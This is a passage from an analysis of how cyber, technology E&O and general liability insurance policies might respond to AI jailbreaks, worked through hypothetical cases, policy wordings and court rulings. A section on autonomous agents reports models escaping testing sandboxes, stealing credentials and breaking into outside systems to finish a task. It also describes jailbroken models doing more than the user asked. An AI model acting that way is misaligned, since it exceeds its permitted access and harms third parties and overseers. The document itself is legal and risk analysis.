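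| Computer system | Systems "operated by you on your own behalf", plus those a vendor hosts for the policyholder | Systems the policyholder operates and either owns or leases, plus a vendor's systems for some sections only | Systems the policyholder leases, owns or operates, with separate terms for a vendor's shared systems |
| Harmful code sent to outsiders | One of the four listed results | One of the five listed events | A malicious act, but the failure must still lie in protecting the policyholder's systems |

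None of the three defines "unauthorised". Coalition's version at least makes clear whose permission counts, and it applies to how the system is used as well as who uses it. Chubb's version adds a test of motive, which could exclude a curious teenager or a security researcher.

Coalition's definition of computer systems could cause trouble for an AI company. Unlike a town council, which runs its computers on its own behalf, a developer that hosts a model runs its servers for paying customers. An insurer might therefore argue that those servers fall outside the definition, especially as the form has a separate E&O section for hosting services. The developer could answer that it owns the servers and runs them for its own profit. That seems the more natural reading, but a developer would be wise to settle the point before buying a policy.

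### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised use

The policyholder would start with its terms of service, which might let customers ask the model questions but forbid them to seek help with weapons. A customer who does so anyway has used the system in a way the developer didn't authorise and defeated a technical measure meant to prevent it. In ordinary speech, that sounds like a security failure. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), the original BBC report on Kimi, describes jailbreaking as a complex process that can take a lot of time and determination, so jailbreaking is hard to dismiss as normal use.

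The insurer would answer that the customer had a valid account and entered text through the normal interface. It would add that the servers ran as designed and that nobody stole a password or copied private data. It would therefore treat the model's bad answer as a problem with the quality of the product.

Two American cases about older kinds of computer fraud show how a court might choose between these descriptions. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), people authorised to submit bills to a health insurer's computer system billed it for care nobody had received. The health insurer had cover for the "fraudulent entry" of data, but New York's highest court held that this covered hackers breaking in, not authorised users who entered false information.

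In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court reached the opposite result. Fraudsters sent emails containing code that made Medidata's email system display them as messages from the company's president, and staff wired the fraudsters about $4.8 million. Nobody had hacked into the system, but the court held that Medidata's computer fraud cover applied because the code had manipulated how the system worked.

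A jailbreak resembles *Universal American* in that the attacker only enters words, and *Medidata* in that the words change how the system behaves. These cases are only rough guides, because each policy had its own wording and neither was a modern cyber policy.

Both sides could also cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a US Supreme Court decision on the federal hacking statute. The court held that a police officer who took money to search a database hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database for his job. The test was whether that part of the computer was closed to him, regardless of his purpose. An insurer could argue that a customer who misuses a chatbot likewise hasn't exceeded their authorised access. The developer could reply that a safeguard closes off part of what the model can do, and that the customer bypassed it.

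The insurer's best argument is probably about what the safeguard protects. A refusal to discuss biological weapons protects the public, whereas a control that stops the model from running code outside its permitted area protects the developer's machines. Chubb's form covers failures in activities that protect the policyholder's computer systems, and a content filter doesn't obviously do that. Coalition's form has a similar difficulty, because it requires a failure of "security of computer systems" before it considers whether anyone's use was unauthorised. (The council's policy also has an AI endorsement that mentions prompt injection, a related way of manipulating a model through its inputs.)

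A jailbreak that produces only text is therefore most likely to be covered under Tokio Marine HCC's wording, where unauthorised use is enough by itself. A claim would be arguable under Coalition's wording and would probably fail under Chubb's. Courts in America and England often resolve ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy, which helps the developer only if the judge finds the wording ambiguous.

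### Case A: the homework assistant

Even if the pupil's jailbreak counts as a security failure, the deployer in Case A may recover very little. Its business interruption cover doesn't apply, because the assistant never stopped working. Its liability cover won't pay for the refunds if the policy resembles Coalition's, which excludes the return of fees from its definition of damages.

Cover for reputational damage is more promising. It replaces profit that a company loses because of bad publicity about a security failure, so it could apply to the cancelled contracts. Tokio Marine HCC's wording includes publicity anywhere on the internet, so the pupil's post might be enough. However, the policy pays only if there was an actual breach, and this cover requires the breach to affect a system that the deployer operates. That may exclude an assistant that calls a model on the developer's servers.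 A deployer that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines has a better argument.

The deployer then sues the developer, whose cyber insurer would probably argue that the claim arises from the developer's contract with the deployer. Coalition excludes most liability for breaking a contract, and Tokio Marine HCC excludes customers' claims that professional services failed, each with some exceptions. The schools and the deployer both complain that a product didn't work as promised, which is the kind of claim technology E&O insurance is meant for.

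The answer would be quite different if the pupil had got the assistant to reveal other pupils' records. Chubb's guide for risk managers places a chatbot's leak of customer information after a prompt injection attack mainly under the cyber policy, and the three wordings all cover liability for exposing private data. Chubb's shorter checklist from July still tells buyers to ask which words in their policy support this. The same weakness could therefore lead to a fairly ordinary cyber claim or hardly any claim, depending on what the pupil asked for.

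### Case B: the attack on the manufacturer

The argument for cover is strongest in Case B because somebody uses the developer's computers to break into another company's. Mindgard believed a jailbroken K2.6 might allow this.

A government test of the newer K3 suggests what such an intruder could do with a capable model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in tests by British and American institutes, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model its initial access, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended manufacturer, though an attacker can try more than ten times.

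The developer and the manufacturer would each turn to their own policy, for different reasons.

The developer needs liability cover because the manufacturer is demanding compensation. It no longer has to argue that bad advice is a security failure. Coalition's definition of a security failure includes sending malicious code from the policyholder's systems to someone else's, and Tokio Marine HCC covers liability for failing to prevent this. The attacker clearly meant harm, which satisfies Chubb's test of motive, and the controls that failed protected the developer's own servers.

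The insurer could still argue that the attacker had permission to run code, since many hosted models routinely run code for customers. That argument is weak once the code leaves the area open to customers. The insurer might also argue that the attacker used stolen passwords and ordinary commands, which may not count as "malicious code". The developer could instead base its claim on unauthorised use of its servers.

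All three forms exclude damage to physical property. If the attack wrecks the manufacturer's machine, the developer's cyber policy won't pay for the machine, even if it pays for the lost data.

The manufacturer has been hacked, and its insurer has little reason to care that the attack began with a jailbreak. Someone maliciously entered the manufacturer's network without permission, which fits all three definitions. The manufacturer's policy can pay for investigators, data restoration and profit lost during the four-day shutdown, whether or not the developer was careless. The shutdown lasted far longer than the eight-hour wait in the council's policy.

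The manufacturer's insurer can then try to recover its payment from the developer, which ran the safeguard. This right, called subrogation, lets an insurer that has paid a claim pursue whoever caused the loss, but only for what the policyholder could have recovered. Suppose the manufacturer loses £200,000 on damaged data and £800,000 in profit, and its insurer pays the full £1 million. If a court treats most of the lost profit as pure economic loss, the insurer might recover little more than £200,000 and have to bear the rest itself.

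If the attacker in Case B downloads the weights and jailbreaks the model on a private computer, none of the developer's computers are involved. The developer's cyber policy then has no security failure to cover under any of the three definitions. The manufacturer's policy works as before. If the attacker uses a hosting company's servers instead, the hosting company would claim on its own cyber policy, with much the same arguments as the developer had.

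### Case D: the report with no victim

The developer in Case D may not have to prove that a security failure occurred to recover its costs. Coalition pays response costs for an "actual or suspected" failure, and Chubb pays them for a failure that the policyholder reasonably suspects. Tokio Marine HCC pays for lawyers to investigate a suspected breach, but its general terms for response costs refer only to a breach, not a suspected one.

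Mindgard's two findings could therefore lead to different results. A developer warned that outsiders might be able to run code on its servers has good reason to suspect an intrusion and hire investigators, but a warning that its model gives advice on weapons is no reason to think that anyone has entered its network. The test itself may not count as unauthorised either, if the developer invites researchers to look for weaknesses, and an honest researcher would lack the malice that Chubb's form requires.

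The developer would still have to pay for most of its engineers' work. Chubb excludes employees' wages and the cost of improving security beyond its earlier level from response costs. Coalition won't pay to find or fix program vulnerabilities as part of restoring data. Tokio Marine HCC offers cover for reducing the risk of another breach, including a security company's advice on protecting the system, but paying for advice is different from paying to retrain a model. Coalition also has a discretionary fund for legal and technical help before any claim arrives, with a limit of £40 in the council's policy.

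Whether a policy covers the regulator's inquiry depends heavily on which regulator is conducting it. Tokio Marine HCC covers proceedings by data protection authorities and excludes most other government action. Chubb's form requires an alleged violation of privacy or cyber laws, which it defines in terms of personal and confidential information. An inquiry into advice on biological weapons would almost certainly fall outside both. Coalition covers inquiries by almost any government body, but only if they arise from a security failure or data breach. The Australian state insurer VMIA's *Cyber Insurance Master Policy Wording* (2026) similarly covers regulatory proceedings over a data breach or a security breach.

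Chubb's guide lists directors' and officers' insurance first among the policies that might cover an investigation into how a company governs its AI. This insurance mainly protects a company's leaders against claims over how they run it. The cyber policy comes second, if privacy or security is involved, and Chubb warns that cover for investigations varies.

Taking the model offline could cost the developer more than its legal fees. If the developer does so voluntarily, Coalition's policy may cover the lost income, provided the insurer agreed beforehand and the shutdown was meant to reduce a covered loss. Tokio Marine HCC's policy requires that an executive reasonably believed the shutdown was necessary to limit the economic impact of a security breach. Both policies exclude the loss if a regulator orders the shutdown, so a developer that waits for an order could lose cover it might have had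 by acting first.

### When a model breaks into other systems by itself

In several incidents this summer, models broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to. Vallance treats these incidents as a different kind of risk from jailbreaks, and they also raise a different problem for insurers.

The best-known example is the attack on Hugging Face in July. *When AI goes off-script*, an analysis for insurers by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that OpenAI had instructed an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, to test its own hacking abilities. The agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. It found an unpatched way out, stole login credentials and reached the open internet without instruction, and then broke into Hugging Face. According to Browne Jacobson, the agent broke in because that was the most efficient way to complete its task,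 not because it had malfunctioned.

Similar escapes happened elsewhere. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations whose tests ended with models hacking real targets. Kimi K3 also escaped a sandbox, a finding that DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* attributes to the research firm Frontier Security. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) says that K3 exploited a configuration flaw to reach the internet but did no direct harm. The K3 escape was unrelated to Mindgard's jailbreak, although it involved the same developer and happened within weeks of it.

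Browne Jacobson thinks cyber policies have broadly kept up with attacks in which people use AI as a tool. It is much less sure about an agent that acts alone, and asks whether a loss caused by the agent's own activity is a covered event. As a warning, it cites the dispute over a data breach at UK Biobank, a British medical research database, in which the main argument was about what triggers cover rather than the breach itself.

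The specimen wordings suggest that the company under attack is fairly well placed to claim. Under Tokio Marine HCC's policy, a company like Hugging Face could show unauthorised access to its systems, and the definition doesn't require the intruder to be human. Chubb's older form is harder to apply because it requires the access to be malicious or fraudulent. An agent that steals credentials to finish a test does what a malicious hacker does, but it's unclear whether a court would call a program malicious when no person wanted the result.

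The agent's owner would find it harder to claim, because it chose to run a hacking test and these policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. The owner would argue that it authorised an attack only inside the sandbox, so the agent used the owner's systems without authorisation when it went further. Coalition's wording allows that argument, but an insurer could reply that the owner set the agent's goal and gave it the means to pursue it. Browne Jacobson reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human supervision from fully autonomous systems, and expects companies that can't show good oversight to face exclusions or higher premiums.

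In a jailbreak, the attacker's bad intent may be obvious, but it is usually hard to decide whether anyone breached a computer system. An escaped agent presents the opposite problem, because the breach is obvious and the intent is in doubt. A claim could involve both problems. Mindgard found that a jailbroken Kimi went beyond what the researchers had requested, so an attacker in Case B might ask for help with one target and the model might attack another. The manufacturer could still claim for an intrusion, but the developer and its insurer would have to argue about whether the attacker or the model had caused it.

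## Whether a technology errors and omissions policy covers it

A technology E&O policy suits the deployer's complaint in Case A better than most cyber cover does, because it doesn't depend on anyone breaking into a computer system. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers E&O more relevant than cyber insurance when an AI system produces faulty output, but warns that coverage isn't assured, partly because insurers didn't write their policies with the probabilistic output of language models in mind.

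### The insuring clause

A policy's insuring clause states what the insurer promises to pay for. In a specimen policy from Corvus, an American insurance firm, the clause covers damages and defence costs resulting from a claim for a "wrongful act" involving the policyholder's technology services or products.

A model hosted by the developer easily counts as a technology service, because Corvus' list includes software as a service and application hosting. Downloaded weights would have to count as a software product. In both cases, the developer must supply the model for a fee or something else of value, and Moonshot gives K3's weights to most users for free. Moonshot could argue that it gets publicity in return, since large consumer products must display the Kimi K3 name, but small deployers don't have to. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023) requires "compensation"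 for software products, which suggests money even more strongly. A developer may therefore have no E&O cover for the free copies.

Corvus' definition of a wrongful act requires only an alleged error, omission or neglect for a service, but for a product the error must also result in a failure "to perform as intended". Embroker's definition includes a lack of reasonable skill and care, a failure to meet agreed specifications, and "the provision of Technology Products". Read literally, the last item covers a complaint about a product even if nobody can identify an error in it.

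Both forms cover alleged wrongful acts as well as actual ones, which matters because a lawsuit can be expensive even if the developer wins. Corvus' form obliges the insurer to defend even a claim that is "groundless, false, or fraudulent", and lets the insurer choose the lawyers. American courts usually require an insurer with this duty to defend a lawsuit if any part of it might fall within the cover. A deployer's allegation of careless safety testing would probably trigger the duty. British insurers more often pay legal costs they have agreed to in advance, as in Hiscox's *Professional indemnity insurance for technology companies* (2022).

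The policy must also cover the claimant's kind of loss. Corvus excludes bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which rules out the victim's claim in Case C and any claim for wrecked machinery in Case B. The manufacturer's financial losses in Case B could qualify, because the form doesn't require the claimant to be a customer. If the cyber and E&O parts of the policy both apply to the manufacturer's claim, the insurer pays under only one, normally the one with the higher limit.

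### Whether a jailbreak is an error

Burns & Wilcox's *Claude AI Models Breach 3 Organizations During Testing* describes a company whose AI platform gives mortgage brokers data on sales and interest rates. If a rate is wrong, the platform has clearly made an error. A jailbreak is harder to classify as an error because somebody deliberately provokes the failure, and every model will misbehave on some input.

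An insurer could argue that the developer knew this and intended the model to refuse most harmful requests, not all. It could say that a model that fails against a determined attacker still performs as intended, just as a safe built to resist a drill for half an hour does its job even if a burglar opens it in two hours. The insurer could cite Conley and Chang's tests at Cisco, in which each of the 15 closed models failed against some of the attacks.

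The developer would reply that it built the safeguard to make the model refuse, and the safeguard failed. Expecting a product to fail sometimes is different from intending it to fail. Software companies know that their programs contain bugs, which is a large part of why they buy E&O insurance.

The developer probably has the better argument about what "intended" means. But Corvus' definition also requires an act, error or omission that caused the failure. If the same jailbreak would have worked on every competing model, it's hard to say what the developer did wrong. The claimant would need to identify a specific mistake, such as testing the safeguards only against single prompts.

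This dispute may matter less than it seems, because a deployer suing for negligence has to prove much the same thing. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the jailbreak, the deployer loses and there are no damages to insure, though the insurer still pays for the defence. If the developer was careless, it owes damages for an error that the insuring clause covers. Liability without coverage is mainly a risk when the developer promised a result, because it can then owe money without having been careless.

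### What the developer promised

Suppose one developer supplies its model "as is", as Moonshot does, while another promises in its contract that its model will refuse at least 99 per cent of harmful requests in an agreed test.

The first developer has little liability to insure in Case A. Its insurer would pay lawyers to argue that the disclaimer bars the deployer's claim, and would pay no damages if they succeeded.

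The second developer can't easily dispute what it intended. If its model refuses only 95 per cent of the test requests, it has broken the contract, but its insurer may refuse to pay because the promise was a guarantee. Corvus' *Smart Tech E&O Coverage Endorsement*, which adds E&O cover to another policy, excludes express warranties and any contractual duty that goes beyond reasonable care by industry standards. Insurers have good reason to exclude guarantees, because they can cost a developer money however careful it is.

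The developer could reply that the deployer is also suing for negligence. Corvus' main form still covers liability the developer would have had without the contract. However, courts often require businesses to recover purely financial losses from each other through contract claims rather than negligence claims, so the developer might owe nothing without the contract.

A more useful exception covers unintentional breach of a written contract. In the main form, it is worded for services but not products, so it protects a hosted model better than a licensed download. The endorsement includes both, but it separately excludes guarantees, so promises stricter than reasonable care are still not covered.

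A promise to use reasonable care, in line with industry standards, therefore works fairly well for both companies, because the deployer can sue if the developer breaks the promise and the developer keeps its insurance. Developers that need to promise more can look for broader policies. At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance* advertises a policy that does not exclude breach of warranties or guarantees, and Chubb offers cover for "performance-based contractual liability".

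The policy might not cover a claim over a promise that no developer could keep, such as a guarantee that nobody can jailbreak its model. Hiscox's *Summary of change* (2025) says the policy doesn't cover a claim if the company knew, or ought to have known, when it signed the contract that it lacked the technical or other resources to perform as promised. An insurer could cite published test results to argue that the developer should have known it couldn't keep the guarantee.

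Technology contracts also often include an indemnity, a promise to bear the other company's losses if outsiders sue it. If the developer had agreed to reimburse the deployer for anything the schools claimed, the insurer would argue that the developer had voluntarily taken on another company's liability. The developer's best reply depends on the policy form. Corvus' main form has an exception for unintentional breach of an indemnity agreement relating to technology services, but the endorsement does not. Embroker's insuring clause includes liability assumed in an "Indemnity Contract", but the policy's definition of that term covers only media claims and network security events.

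Corvus also excludes claims for misleading advertising, so a lawsuit based on a web page that called the model safe could fall outside the policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* argues that coverage usually depends on how the claimant frames the claim rather than on the technology. A deployer that hopes to collect from the developer's insurer has a reason to allege careless engineering instead of false advertising.

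### Case A in figures

Assume that the developer hosts the model and promised reasonable care, and that its testing was careless. Its policy follows Corvus' main form, with a limit of $1 million that includes defence costs. The retention, which is the amount the developer must pay first, is $50,000. (Higher limits are available. At-Bay sells up to $10 million.)

After the pupil's jailbreak, the deployer refunds $300,000 to the schools and pays them another $150,000 to cover switching products during the school year. It also loses $400,000 in profit it expected from renewals. The developer settles for all these losses with the insurer's consent, and returns $100,000 the deployer had paid to use the model.

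| Cost to the developer | Amount | Covered, before the retention and limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's refunds to the schools | $300,000 | Yes |
| The schools' switching costs, paid by the deployer | $150,000 | Yes |
| The deployer's lost profit from renewals | $400,000 | Probably |
| Return of the deployer's payments for the model | $100,000 | No, because these are the developer's own fees |
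| The developer's lawyers | $250,000 | Yes |
| Repairing the safeguards | $200,000 | No, because this corrects the developer's own work |
| **Total** | **$1,400,000** | **$1,100,000** |

Subtracting the retention leaves $1,050,000, so the insurer pays its $1 million limit. The developer pays the other $400,000 itself.

The deployer's $400,000 in lost profit is the item whose coverage is most doubtful. Corvus' definition of damages excludes "future profits" without specifying whose, so the insurer could argue that it excludes the deployer's. The developer would reply that the phrase means the developer's own profits, since the words around it concern restitution and giving up gains. That seems the better reading, especially as lost profit is one of the most common losses when a business customer sues. If the insurer won this argument, it would pay $650,000 and the developer $750,000.

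A cap on liability in the contract would change the result much more. Software suppliers often limit what they owe to the fees the customer paid over the past year. With a cap of $100,000, the developer's lawyers would cost more than the damages, and the insurer would pay $300,000 in total after the retention.

The developer might prefer to keep fighting, because a settlement could encourage other customers to sue. But if it refuses a settlement that the insurer recommends and the deployer would accept, the insurer covers no more than 70 per cent of the extra damages and defence costs. If the developer turns down a $600,000 settlement and is then ordered to pay $850,000, for example, it would have to pay at least $75,000 of the extra $250,000, plus its share of the extra legal bills.

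Other customers may well sue too. Corvus' form treats all claims arising from related facts as a single claim. If 20 deployers sue over the same jailbreak, the developer pays one $50,000 retention instead of 20, but the same $1 million limit must cover all the claims and legal bills.

The deployer might also refuse to pay the developer's latest bill. Embroker's form covers withheld fees, excluding profit, if there is written evidence that the client would bring a larger covered claim in response. Hiscox used to pay outstanding fees in limited situations but removed that cover in its new wording.

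### The deployer's own policy

The schools will complain to the deployer, which can't expect to escape liability by blaming the model. Ropes & Gray cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal made the airline honour a discount its chatbot had invented.

The deployer's insurer might still argue that the error was the developer's. Corvus' main form covers wrongful acts by an insured person or company, and an outside developer is neither. The deployer would answer that the schools are complaining about the deployer's own mistakes, since it chose the model, added no suitable filter for children and sold it as a homework assistant. Because the form covers alleged errors, that argument should at least get the deployer a defence. The endorsement also covers errors by "any person for whom the Insured is legally liable", but that wording probably fits a subcontractor better than a developer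 that sells the same model to thousands of businesses.

Even if the deployer wins that argument, its policy would cover only the $150,000 in switching costs and its lawyers' fees, less the retention. The $300,000 in refunds doesn't count as damages, because the deployer is returning fees it charged. E&O insurance doesn't cover the deployer's lost renewals, because nobody is suing it for them. The developer's insurer, however, would treat the same refunds as a customer's loss. The deployer therefore has a strong reason to sue the developer, unless it accepted a licence that disclaims all liability.

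Under Corvus' form, any money the deployer's insurer recovers from the developer first repays the insurer's recovery costs, then whatever the insurer has paid out. Any remainder goes towards the deployer's uninsured losses.

Some newer policies deal with other companies' models directly. Shapefin's *Counterpart expands AI coverage with new technology E&O agreement* describes cover for errors from a policyholder's own AI tools and from those of third parties. Hiscox (2025) advertises explicit cover for technology companies that use, build or advise on AI. Recamara reports in *Hiscox revamps tech insurance product with AI focus* that this includes using AI in day-to-day operations.

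A technology E&O policy may not cover a deployer outside the technology industry. A clothing shop with a customer-service chatbot sells clothes, not technology services. Even if it bought such a policy, a complaint about the chatbot might not involve a service the shop provides to others for a fee.

### Deliberate acts, fines and biological weapons

Corvus excludes an insured's wilful, deliberate, dishonest or criminal acts. The person who carries out the jailbreak is normally an outsider, so their crime doesn't trigger the exclusion. The insurer would have to rely on something the developer did. For example, if the developer loosened a filter because customers complained that the model refused too much, the insurer could argue that this was a deliberate decision by people who understood the danger.

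The developer would answer that it deliberately changed a setting but didn't deliberately cause harm. If every conscious business decision counted as a deliberate act, the policy would cover very little. Corvus also attributes only senior managers' conduct and knowledge to the company, so an engineer's private doubts about the filter wouldn't count as the company's knowledge.

The insurer must pay for the defence until a final judgment establishes that the conduct was deliberate, and the developer must then repay the defence costs. Embroker's form limits the exclusion further, to an insured whom a court or regulator has found to have committed such conduct. A developer whose internal emails suggest deliberate conduct therefore has a good reason to settle before any such finding.

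Fines are harder to insure. Corvus's E&O cover excludes them from damages and also excludes government claims to enforce the law. Embroker's form does include fines arising from a technology wrongful act in damages, where the law allows insurers to pay them. But its insurer could argue that the form covers regulatory investigations only under data protection laws, which would leave out an inquiry into weapons advice.

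Even if a policy covers fines, the law may prevent the insurer from paying them. Ropes & Gray notes that the rules vary by country, and that penalties under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Defence costs are more commonly insurable than fines.

Corvus' form also excludes losses arising out of any chemical or biological weapon, and this exclusion could easily come up after a jailbreak like Kimi's. If the pupil in Case A had posted advice about such a weapon, an insurer might try to use the exclusion against the schools' refund claims. The deployer could reply that there was only text about a weapon, which is a strong answer as long as nobody has built one.

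### Case D: no claim to insure

Lockton's *Understanding Technology Errors and Omissions Coverage* describes this insurance as covering the cost of claims by third parties, and Case D involves no such claims. The E&O cover in Corvus' form requires a written demand for money or another remedy, or the start of legal proceedings, so an email that merely reports a jailbreak wouldn't trigger it. Legal costs from before a claim don't count as defence expenses, and the form wouldn't pay to repair or recall the model even if somebody sued.

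Add-on covers might pay some of the developer's costs. Fees for outside specialists are the most likely to be covered, because the cyber part of Corvus' form defines a security breach to include use "by an authorized person in an unauthorized manner", which describes a jailbreak quite well. This cover could pay for experts to find out what happened if the developer bought it and the insurer agreed to the expense beforehand. It would apply only if the security firm tested the hosted model.

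The engineers' wages are much harder to recover. Embroker sells an AI endorsement that pays up to $150,000 to fix, modify or remove a flawed AI system at a client's request, even before a formal claim. No customer has complained in Case D, so this cover wouldn't apply, but a request from one worried deployer might be enough to trigger it.

The same endorsement covers defence costs for regulatory investigations into how the policyholder creates, markets or uses its AI systems. This fits the regulator's inquiry in Case D better than ordinary cyber cover for privacy investigations does.

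If the developer takes the model offline, Embroker's main form can cover the lost income. Unlike the Coalition and Tokio Marine HCC policies, it can do so even when a government orders the shutdown. But the shutdown must result from a network security event, which Embroker defines mainly as a data breach or an attack that disables computers, so a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text probably doesn't qualify.

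## Who pays if people are injured

The victim in Case C has medical bills and lost earnings, and the attacker has no money. If the victim wins damages from the developer, the developer will need a policy that covers injuries to people. Its cyber and technology E&O policies almost certainly won't pay, so the developer will have to rely on its general liability policy. It will then matter whether someone else's deliberate attack can count as an accident under that policy.

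### Why cyber and E&O policies leave out injuries

Insurers exclude bodily injury from cyber and E&O policies mainly to avoid covering the same loss twice. General liability insurers price their policies for injuries, using long records of falls, burns and faulty products. E&O insurers price theirs for clients' financial losses, which contracts often cap, but those caps don't limit claims by strangers with lifelong injuries.

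The bodily injury exclusion often covers more than physical harm. According to *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, these policies typically define bodily injury to include emotional distress, mental anguish and humiliation. The exclusion could therefore also apply to a victim who escaped physical harm but developed severe anxiety.

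Some policies make exceptions. Cyber policies often cover distress from a privacy breach, and media liability policies, which insure against claims such as defamation, generally make an exception for mental and emotional harm. Neither helps someone with a physical injury. Some insurers also sell contingent bodily injury cover, which adds back injuries resulting from a covered technology error or security failure. That would suit the developer in Case C best, but the developer would still have to show that the jailbreak was such an error or failure.

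The wording of the bodily injury exclusion in the developer's E&O policy matters if the victim sues the deployer first. Suppose the deployer pays the victim $2 million and then sues the developer to recover it. If the policy excludes claims "for" bodily injury, the developer can argue that the deployer is claiming for its own financial loss. That argument will probably fail if the policy excludes claims "arising out of" bodily injury.

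### Whether an attack can be an accident

A standard American general liability policy covers bodily injury only if an "occurrence" caused it, and defines an occurrence as an accident. Courts usually judge whether an event was an accident from the policyholder's standpoint, so the attack in Case C could qualify even though the attacker acted deliberately.

In *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc* (2018), a 13-year-old pupil sued a construction company for negligently hiring and supervising an employee who, she alleged, had sexually abused her while working at her school. The company's insurer argued that there was no accident because the company had hired him on purpose. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument, holding that the abuse could still be an unexpected and independent event from the company's point of view, even though the employee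 had acted deliberately.

British law is similar. In *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Company of Hanover Ltd* (2021), a doorman killed a man with a neck hold outside a bar in Aberdeen, and the man's widow claimed from the insurer of the doorman's employer. The policy excluded deliberate acts, but the UK Supreme Court ruled against the insurer. *Deliberate or Reckless Acts* (Macken, 2021) explains that the court took "deliberate" to mean acting with intent to cause the consequences, which is different from recklessness.

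These rulings favour the developer in Case C, which has even less connection to the attacker than an employer has to its staff. But more recent decisions under California law have favoured insurers. In a 2025 case, victims of a school shooting in Washington, DC, sued SureFire, which makes gun accessories, over its marketing. Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty To Defend* (2025) reports that a federal court found no occurrence and ruled that the insurer did not have to defend the company.

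A Delaware judge followed that reasoning in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026). Meta wanted its insurers to defend it against thousands of lawsuits alleging that its platforms had harmed children, including about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individuals. Applying California law, the judge ruled against Meta because the lawsuits alleged only deliberate conduct by the company, with no independent and unforeseen event contributing to the harm. They alleged that Meta had designed its platforms on purpose to hold users' attention. If it had, harmful posts by other people were a predictable result. The judge made no finding about what Meta had done or intended.

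The insurer in Case C would apply the same test to the developer. The developer chose to release the model, decided how strict to make the safeguards, and knew some users would try to bypass them. On this view, a successful attack was a predictable result of those choices.

The developer can reply, with good reason, that a jailbroken model does what its developer tried to prevent, whereas Meta's platforms allegedly caused harm by doing what Meta wanted, which was to keep children watching. Its case would be even better if someone had made a plain mistake, such as leaving a filter switched off after maintenance. The Delaware judge contrasted the conduct alleged against Meta with real accidents, such as a misprint in an advertisement or the slip of a chainsaw. An engineer forgetting to turn a filter back on seems much closer to those accidents.

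Foreseeability is a problem for the developer because it affects both liability and cover. To win damages, the victim must show that the developer could have foreseen a criminal using the model. The insurer can use the same evidence to argue that the attack wasn't an accident and so isn't covered. But this argument can't always succeed, because the California court said in *Ledesma* that a policy covering accidents covers negligence, and negligence nearly always involves a foreseeable risk.

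Courts therefore have to decide how foreseeable an attack must be before it stops being an accident. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Bloomberg Government's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability* that the standard in the SureFire case is easier for insurers to meet than the usual one, which is whether the policyholder expected or intended the harm.

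Both recent rulings could still be overturned. SureFire has appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case*. In May the Delaware judge refused to reconsider the Meta decision but cleared the way for an appeal (*Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument*, 2026). By then a California jury had found Meta negligent in one of the lawsuits. The judge said this didn't affect his ruling, because a company can be negligent without causing an "accident" in the insurance sense.

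Santiago (2026) reports in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* that a similar dispute between Google and the insurer AIG will go ahead in California. Barnes & Thornburg also points out that most American courts treat a deliberate act as an occurrence if its result was unexpected and unintended. The developer would probably do better in a state whose courts take that view.

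### What a general liability policy would pay

In this example, the victim wins $3 million from a developer that has a general liability policy with a limit of $1 million per occurrence and a $5 million umbrella policy above it. If the attack counts as an accident and no exclusion applies, the general liability insurer pays $1 million and the umbrella insurer pays $2 million. Standard American general liability policies also pay the defence lawyers on top of the limit. If the attack isn't an accident, the umbrella policy usually won't pay either, for the same reason, and the developer must pay the whole $3 million and its own lawyers.

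An insurer's duty to defend is broader than its duty to pay damages, so the insurer could pay the developer's legal costs and still leave the developer to pay the victim. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) notes that the Meta ruling concerned only the defence. But an insurer that doesn't have to defend a lawsuit will rarely have to pay the damages.

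If several people are hurt, the number of occurrences affects how much cover is available. Most American courts count causes, so one faulty safeguard might be a single occurrence however many people it affects. In *Koikos v. Travelers* (2003), a gunman shot two people at a restaurant, and they sued its owner over poor security. Florida's Supreme Court instead counted each shooting as a separate occurrence, which made more insurance available.

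A technology company's general liability policy may also exclude the service that caused the injury. ISO, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, publishes endorsements that remove coverage for liability arising from data processing and computer programming services. If a developer's policy has one of these, its E&O insurer could refuse the claim because it involves an injury, and its general liability insurer could refuse it because it involves software. Some general liability policies now also exclude AI.

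The date of the injury can create another gap. If somebody downloads a model in 2026 and uses it to hurt someone in 2029, the developer must usually rely on its 2029 policy, which may be much narrower than the one it had when it released the model.

### Exclusions for biological agents, war and terrorism

If the attacker in Case C uses a biological weapon, several more exclusions could apply, most of which insurers wrote without software companies in mind.

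London insurers often use CL370, a clause they first wrote for marine policies. It excludes liability "directly or indirectly caused by" certain weapons. They also use NMA2918, an endorsement that excludes war and terrorism. American insurers mostly rely on ISO's forms. The table shows how five of these clauses might affect the developer's claim.

| Clause | Key words | Likely effect on the developer |
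|---|---|---|
| CL370 | "any chemical, biological, bio-chemical, or electromagnetic weapon" | Probably excludes the claim, whoever used the weapon. |
| ISO communicable disease endorsement | "actual or alleged transmission of a communicable disease" | Probably excludes an infection that spreads between people, but not a poisoning. |
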